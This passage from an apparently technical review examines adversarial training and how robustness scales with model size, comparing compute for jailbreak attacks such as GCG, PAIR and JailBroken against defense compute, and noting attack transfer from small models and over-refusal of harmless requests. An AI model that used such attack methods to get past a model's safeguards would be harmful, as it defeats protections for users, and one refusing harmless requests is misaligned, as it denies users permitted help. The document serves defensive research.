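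Data probably accounts for most of the progress since TRADES. With $\beta = 6$, the 46-million-parameter WideResNet had 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% robust accuracy. The 79-million-parameter network is less than twice as large, but it scored 8 points higher on clean images and 15 points higher under a stronger attack. Among other changes, it trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, which the older network did not use.

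### Using attacks to raise clean accuracy

Training on attacked images can also improve clean accuracy, and the improvement was greater in larger networks. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained ImageNet classifiers on a mixture of clean and attacked images. They wanted higher accuracy on clean images, so they used small attacks that changed each pixel by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

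Simply mixing the images made residual networks worse. Xie and Yuille had already found that batch normalization works poorly on such mixtures. The new method, AdvProp, gives each kind of image its own normalization statistics:

- Attack a batch of clean images, using the normalization layers reserved for attacked images.
- Run the clean batch through one set of normalization layers and the attacked batch through the other.
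- Add the two losses and update the network. All the other layers are shared.
- After training, discard the normalization layers for attacked images.

The table shows clean accuracy after ordinary training and the change, in percentage points, from each way of adding attacked images.

| Network | Ordinary training | Simple mixing | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | −3.2 | +0.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | −1.8 | +0.6 |
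| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | −2.0 | +0.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | −1.4 | +0.8 |

With simple mixing, the loss of ordinary accuracy more than halved between the smallest network and the largest. Xie and colleagues report only ordinary accuracy for these networks, so the losses can't be compared at equal robustness.

AdvProp's gain doubled over the same range, even though the larger networks had fewer errors to correct. It removed about 1.7% of ResNet-50's errors and 3.9% of ResNet-200's. The pattern was similar in EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks numbered B0 to B7 in order of size. Networks smaller than B4 gained at most 0.4 points, and those larger than B4 gained at least 0.6. B7's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.2%.

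The gains grew more steeply with model size on harder photographs. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, AdvProp raised B0's accuracy by 0.4 points, from 6.7% to 7.1%, and B7's by 7.0 points, from 37.7% to 44.7%.

Xie and colleagues suggest that larger networks are better at learning one internal representation that suits both clean and attacked images. To test this, they ran the trained networks on clean images with the normalization meant for attacked ones. This lowered B0's accuracy by 3.4 points but B7's by only 1.9, so the larger network processed the two kinds of image more alike. Larger networks also benefited from stronger attacks. B0 did best when attacks changed each pixel by at most 1 (77.6%, compared with 77.1% for changes of up to 4), while B7 did best with changes of up to 4 (85.2%, compared with 85.0% for changes of at most 1).

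Network design also affects the loss. Simple mixing raised B7's accuracy by 0.6 points but lowered that of every ResNet. *RobustART* (2021), a benchmark of network designs and training techniques, trained networks on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Clean accuracy rose in vision transformers and in MLP-Mixers, which also work without convolutions, but fell in convolutional networks. If a large transformer loses less accuracy than a small convolutional network, the reason may therefore be its design rather than its size.

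The gains also take a lot of compute. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that AdvProp needs seven times as many forward and backward passes as ordinary training, and that cutting the training epochs by the same factor was not a satisfactory fix.

### Classifiers built from language models

In Howe and colleagues' experiments, Pythia models of every size kept or improved their accuracy on clean text during adversarial training on GCG, so there was no loss that a larger size could reduce.

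The attack may explain much of this. It adds tokens to the end of an email and leaves the evidence of spam in the original text intact. An attack on an image, by contrast, can overwrite faint signals that an ordinary classifier uses, as in the task with one reliable feature. A text classifier can learn to ignore the added tokens without losing useful evidence, at least when the end of a clean text rarely matters. If a few emails could be recognized as spam only by their last words, an adversarially trained model might start to misclassify them without much effect on its average accuracy.

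Most of the tasks are also easy, which can hide a cost. The same happens with images. When Zhang and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5, clean accuracy fell by only 0.25 points on MNIST but by 9.6 points on CIFAR-10. The table gives the lowest clean accuracies that Howe and colleagues measured before adversarial training:

| Task | Smallest Pythia model | Largest Pythia model |
|---|---|---|
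| PasswordMatch | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| WordLength | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| IMDB | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| Helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |

PasswordMatch and Spam are easy even for the smallest model. On Helpful, the models had little accuracy to lose above the roughly 50% that random guessing would give. IMDB and WordLength are better tests because the smallest models were well above chance but far from perfect, and adversarial training did not lower their accuracy on either task.

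The clean examples in each round of extra training may also have offset a small loss of ordinary accuracy. A proper measurement of the loss would compare each model with a copy that had the same amount of additional training on clean examples only.

### Refusals and lost helpfulness in chat models

Chat models are more likely to lose ordinary performance, because a defense can interfere with what users want. One example is over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. To compare sizes fairly, researchers would bring the models to the same attack success rate, then measure how many harmless requests each model refuses and how well it does ordinary tasks.

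In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training with attacks on embeddings cut a chat model's MMLU-Pro score by almost half. The experiments all used the same 8-billion-parameter model, so they can't show whether a larger one would have lost less.

Refusal rates on benign prompts can be misleading on their own. In Young's tests, the smaller LlamaGuard classifier blocked far more benign prompts than the larger one, but it also blocked many more harmful prompts.

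Canale's safety corrections indicate more directly that size helps, although they involved no attacker. The smallest Qwen2.5 model usually failed to reach its targets for false answers and risky dispositions without damaging its general knowledge. Small chat models may have the same difficulty in adversarial training, which also has to change a model's behavior without damaging what it already knows.

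## The compute a defender must spend as attackers spend more

A developer trains a model against attacks of a certain strength, but attackers can then run longer ones. The benefit of adversarial training therefore also depends on how much extra compute each side needs to keep up with the other. Howe and colleagues studied this by plotting attack compute against defense compute for Pythia models of different sizes.

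### Attack compute plotted against defense compute

The plot has one line for each model size. The horizontal axis shows how much compute the developer has spent on adversarial training. The vertical axis shows how much an attacker must then spend on one input for a 2% chance of success. Both axes are logarithmic.

To find each point, the researchers ran GCG on a set of test inputs and recorded the attack success rate after every step. They then estimated how many steps it took to reach a 2% success rate. If the rate was 1% after six steps and 3% after seven, they used 6.5 steps. They divided the total compute by the number of inputs. Their test sets had 500 examples, so a 2% rate means about ten successes, and a few chance successes can move a point noticeably.

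If $D$ is the defense compute and $A$ is the attack compute needed, a straight line with slope $s$ means that

$$A \propto D^{\,s}$$

When the defender doubles their compute, the attacker must double theirs if the slope is 1, but needs a smaller increase if the slope is below 1.

Howe and colleagues don't give the slopes as numbers, but if the slope were 0.5, for illustration, doubling the defense compute would raise the compute an attacker needs by only 41%. To make the attacker spend ten times as much, the defender would have to spend 100 times as much.

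If both sides keep doubling their compute, attacks succeed more and more often. Howe and colleagues describe an attack's success rate $\rho$ by fitting its odds to a power of the attack compute $\kappa$:

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \propto \kappa^{a}$$

The next table assumes a slope of 0.5 and sets $a$ to 1, which is also an invented value.

| Compute on both sides | Attack compute needed for 2% success | Actual success rate |
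|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Starting level | 2% |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 2.8% |
| 16 times | 4 times | 7.5% |
| 1,024 times | 32 times | 40% |

On Spam, the slope was below 1 for every model size. It was even lower when the researchers tested the models with a different attack or moved the added text, because less of the protection transferred. In the 2024 talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, gave an earlier interpretation of the data that was more favorable to defenders. He said that doubling the defense compute would double the compute an attacker needs, but that defense still took orders of magnitude more compute than attack.

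### How defense could win at a large enough size

The lines for larger models lie further up and to the left, which means that for the same defense compute, a larger model takes more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues argue that if this trend continues, attacking one input will eventually take more compute than defending the model. This could happen even if every slope stays below 1, because the developer can move to a larger model's line instead of moving along the current model's line.

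The shift toward the defender makes sense because a larger model takes more compute to run for both sides, but the defender needs fewer runs. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* estimates that the compute needed to hold a 128-step GCG attack to 10% success grows as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is model size, while the compute for the attack itself grows in proportion to $N$. For a model 100 times larger, the ratio of attack compute to defense compute is therefore about six times higher.

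Part of this advantage disappears if the developer uses the same share of pretraining compute for defense at every model size. A model 100 times larger then gets 100 times as much adversarial training, about six times what it needs to hold the attack to 10%. With a slope of 0.5, the surplus raises the compute the attacker needs by a factor of 2.5, to 250 times as much in total. The larger model is safer, but the attacker's compute has grown only 2.5 times as much as the defender's.

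A rough calculation shows how far away the crossover might be. Defending the 2.6-billion-parameter Pythia model on Spam took about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs. If emails are about 300 tokens long, that equals roughly 50 GCG attacks of 128 steps. Since the compute an attacker needs grows relative to the defender's as $N^{0.40}$, a single attack would match the whole defense only for a model about 18,000 times larger, with some 46 trillion parameters. Uncertainty in the exponent alone puts that factor anywhere from about 850 to 50 million. The trend favors the defender as models grow, but the estimate is too uncertain for a developer to know what size would be enough.

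### Whether the shift continues

The lines come from classifiers with at most 11.6 billion parameters, mostly on easy tasks. Even within that range, larger models don't always make extra attack compute less effective. Before adversarial training, GCG's success rate on PasswordMatch and WordLength rose about equally fast with attack compute for every Pythia size, and BEAST's success rate on Spam rose faster for larger models.

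The curve fitted to the Pythia data suggests that the exponent for defense compute may also increase with model size. If it reached 1, defense compute would have to grow as fast as attack compute, and larger models would stop gaining an advantage over attackers.

The best counterargument is that defenders don't have to rely on model size. Howe and colleagues note that GCG is an inefficient way to find training examples and that attacks on a model's internal representations might change the slopes in the defender's favor. Training on embedding attacks took about 300 times fewer passes through the model than an earlier GCG-based method. A 50-fold saving would close the gap in the calculation above without a larger model, provided the model ended up just as robust. An attacker who can only submit text can't use embedding attacks to save compute in the same way.

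### Whether attackers keep using the same method

A line measured with GCG shows only how much compute GCG needs, and attackers can use other algorithms. *Risk Under Pressure* compares three attacks on Qwen2.5 chat models. One of them, JailBroken, picks at random from eight ready-made ways to disguise a request, such as role play or encoding the text. The table shows the average compute each attack had used per request, in trillions of FLOPs, by the time it had succeeded on half of the harmful requests.

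| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Increase from smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| JailBroken | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

An attacker who wants to save compute would choose JailBroken at every model size. Moving to the largest model therefore raises the compute the attacker needs from 8.2 to 22.8, and the much higher compute required for GCG adds no protection.

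The 2.8-fold increase is a rough figure. The compute formula includes an 8-billion-parameter judge model, which checks every answer and uses the same compute whatever the size of the target. This narrows the relative gap in compute per attempt between small and large targets, so dividing the totals by model size doesn't give the number of attempts. The published details also aren't fully consistent. With the stated text lengths, one judgment would take about 30 trillion FLOPs, more than JailBroken's total for any of these models.

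Success rates avoid this problem and show the same pattern. Within ten attempts, GCG succeeded 99% of the time against the smallest model and 73% against the largest. JailBroken's rate fell only from 99% to 94%, and PAIR's from 99% to 97%. But ten steps is a very short run for GCG, and a longer one might have narrowed the difference between the model sizes.

Training against one kind of attack can even make another kind easier. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning on adversarial prompts written in ordinary language. Attackers needed slightly more compute to reach 50% success against it with JailBroken (24.5 trillion FLOPs, up from 21.2) and clearly more with PAIR (44.8, up from 31.3), but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. On a plot like Howe and colleagues', the line for GCG would slope downward.

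An attack that needs little compute is also easy to train against if the defender knows about it. Generating thousands of JailBroken prompts, for example, takes far less compute than running GCG on thousands of examples. But attackers can design new attacks after seeing the defense. *Risk Under Pressure* cites a study in which attacks tailored to 12 recent defenses succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had found almost no failures.

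### Whether the compute counts are fair

The plot compares the compute for training a model once with the compute for attacking one input, but a spam filter may face millions of attacks after a single round of training. In the rough calculation above, attackers who together ran more than about 50 attacks of 128 steps would have used more compute than the defender. By total compute, defenders may therefore have the advantage today.

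But no single attacker spends that total, and each compares their own compute with what a success is worth to them. Howe and colleagues also ran GCG separately on every input, while an attacker could find one text that works on many inputs and share it. Adding up the attacks moves every line upward by the same factor and leaves the slopes unchanged, so if both sides keep scaling up, the attackers' position still improves relative to the defender's.

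A more serious objection is that attackers may not need to run the large model. In *Risk Under Pressure*, GCG texts found on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters worked 15% of the time against Qwen3-8B. The rate soon levelled off and never reached 50%, but 15% is far above the 2% in Howe and colleagues' plot. If attackers can always search on a small model, their compute stops growing with the size of the target, while the compute for defense still grows as $N^{0.60}$. The eventual advantage would then go to the attacker instead of the defender.

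Adversarial training might block most of these borrowed attacks. The 15% result comes from a model without adversarial training on GCG, and the prompt injections that OpenAI's attacker wrote for one model often failed against others. Defenders can also search for attacks on a small model and train a large one on them, as the SecPO researchers did. So this objection depends on how well attacks transfer to a large model after adversarial training, which neither study measured at several sizes.

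The defender may also have to pay more than once. *Risk Under Pressure* tested Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after successive stages of its training:

| After this stage | Compute for 50% success with JailBroken (trillions of FLOPs) | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 52.4 | 50% |
| Training on preferences between answers | 40.9 | 67% |
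| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 25.7 | 90% |

These stages, none of which was adversarial training in the sense used here, show that later training for other purposes can undo a model's resistance to attacks. A developer who frequently updates a model may therefore have to repeat part of the defense after each update.

### Whether a 2% success rate is low enough

An attacker with a 2% chance of success on each input can try many inputs. If the attempts are independent, 50 of them give a 64% chance of at least one success, and 150 give a 95% chance. A few successes against a spam filter do little harm, but even one may be unacceptable for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

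A stricter target could require far more defense. With the invented values from before, a slope of 0.5 and $a = 1$, an attacker needs only a hundredth as much compute for a 0.02% success rate as for a 2% rate. To make the 0.02% rate as hard to reach as the 2% rate was, the developer has to raise the attacker's compute requirement 100-fold, which takes 10,000 times as much defense compute. The formula breaks down at very low rates because real attacks can't be shorter than one step.

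Adversarial training doesn't have to stop every attack by itself. Developers can also limit the number of attempts, close accounts that keep trying, or add a separate filter. If the filter independently caught 98% of the attacks that got past the model, a 2% attack success rate would fall to 0.04%. But real filters often share weaknesses with the model, and an attacker can search for text that fools both. Howe and colleagues considered a filter that flags improbable text, as measured by perplexity. The BEAST attack raised average perplexity in only 9 of 21 examples and maximum perplexity in 2.

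*Risk Under Pressure* suggests a looser goal, borrowed from computer security, of making an attack take more effort than it is worth. By that standard, 2% might be enough if each attempt took a lot of effort. But Gleave points out that a more capable model is also more valuable to attack. If the value of a successful attack rises as fast as the compute needed to achieve it, making the model larger does not deter attackers.

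### Extra computation when the model answers

A developer can also spend compute on defense after training by having the model reason longer before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues (2025) found that this protects language models against many text attacks but helps much less against altered images. On the Attack-Bard image set, attacks succeeded against OpenAI's o1 model 46% of the time with little reasoning and still 39% of the time with the most.

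In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose that a model benefits from extra computation only if it can still interpret the attacked input and follow instructions about it, and that adversarial training makes this possible. They therefore predict that extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust.

The experiment used three models from the LLaVA family, which answer questions about images and differ in how much adversarial training they had. A PGD attack tried to make each model give a wrong answer, for example that a soccer ball is a cube. The defense told the model to trust a written description over the image if the two conflicted, then gave a correct description one or more times. The table shows the average number of PGD steps the attack needed across four images and three kinds of question, when it could change each pixel by up to 64/255.

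| Model | Adversarial training | No description | One description | Five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA | Image encoder only, up to 2/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Pretraining and later tuning, up to 8/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The number of steps rose by 19% for the model without adversarial training and by 149% for the most robust one. Most of the 149% increase came from giving the description once. With a smaller attack limit of 16/255, the number of steps also rose noticeably for the middle model, from 18.8 to 27.2, and the attack usually didn't succeed against the most robust model within its 100 steps.

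This defense has an unrealistic advantage because the description contains the right answer. When the researchers repeated random tokens instead, the benefit was smaller and irregular. A real defender wouldn't know what the image shows, so reasoning is a better test.

For that, McDonald and colleagues returned to Attack-Bard, whose 200 images were altered to fool other models. They compared direct answers with answers after a short written description and chain of reasoning:

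| Model | Gain from reasoning, clean images | Attacked images, direct answer | Attacked images, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 12.5 points | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | 9.5 | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 10.5 | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion parameters | 5.0 | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 10.5 | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The two adversarially trained models gained as much on attacked images as on clean ones, while the other three gained about half as much or less. The last two models chose among 1,000 labels instead of 30, so their accuracy isn't comparable with the others', but their small gains suggest that size can't replace adversarial training here. The differences between models are uncertain. LLaVA-v1.5 gained 4.5 points less than Delta2-LLaVA, which is only nine images, and the researchers tested whether each model's gain was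 significant but didn't test the difference between models.

Thousands of extra reasoning tokens made InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters, clearly more accurate on attacked images after its image encoder was adversarially trained, but helped the original model little. Some versions trained with more weight on resisting attacks also gained little from longer reasoning, perhaps because training had already achieved most of the possible improvement.

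If these results carry over to text, Howe and colleagues' plot understates the value of adversarial training, because it leaves out the extra protection that reasoning can add afterwards. But the developer has to spend compute on reasoning for every request, including harmless ones, and so loses some of the advantage of spending it on defense only once. McDonald and colleagues didn't give several sizes of one model the same adversarial training, so we can't tell from their results whether larger models gain more from combining adversarial training with reasoning.
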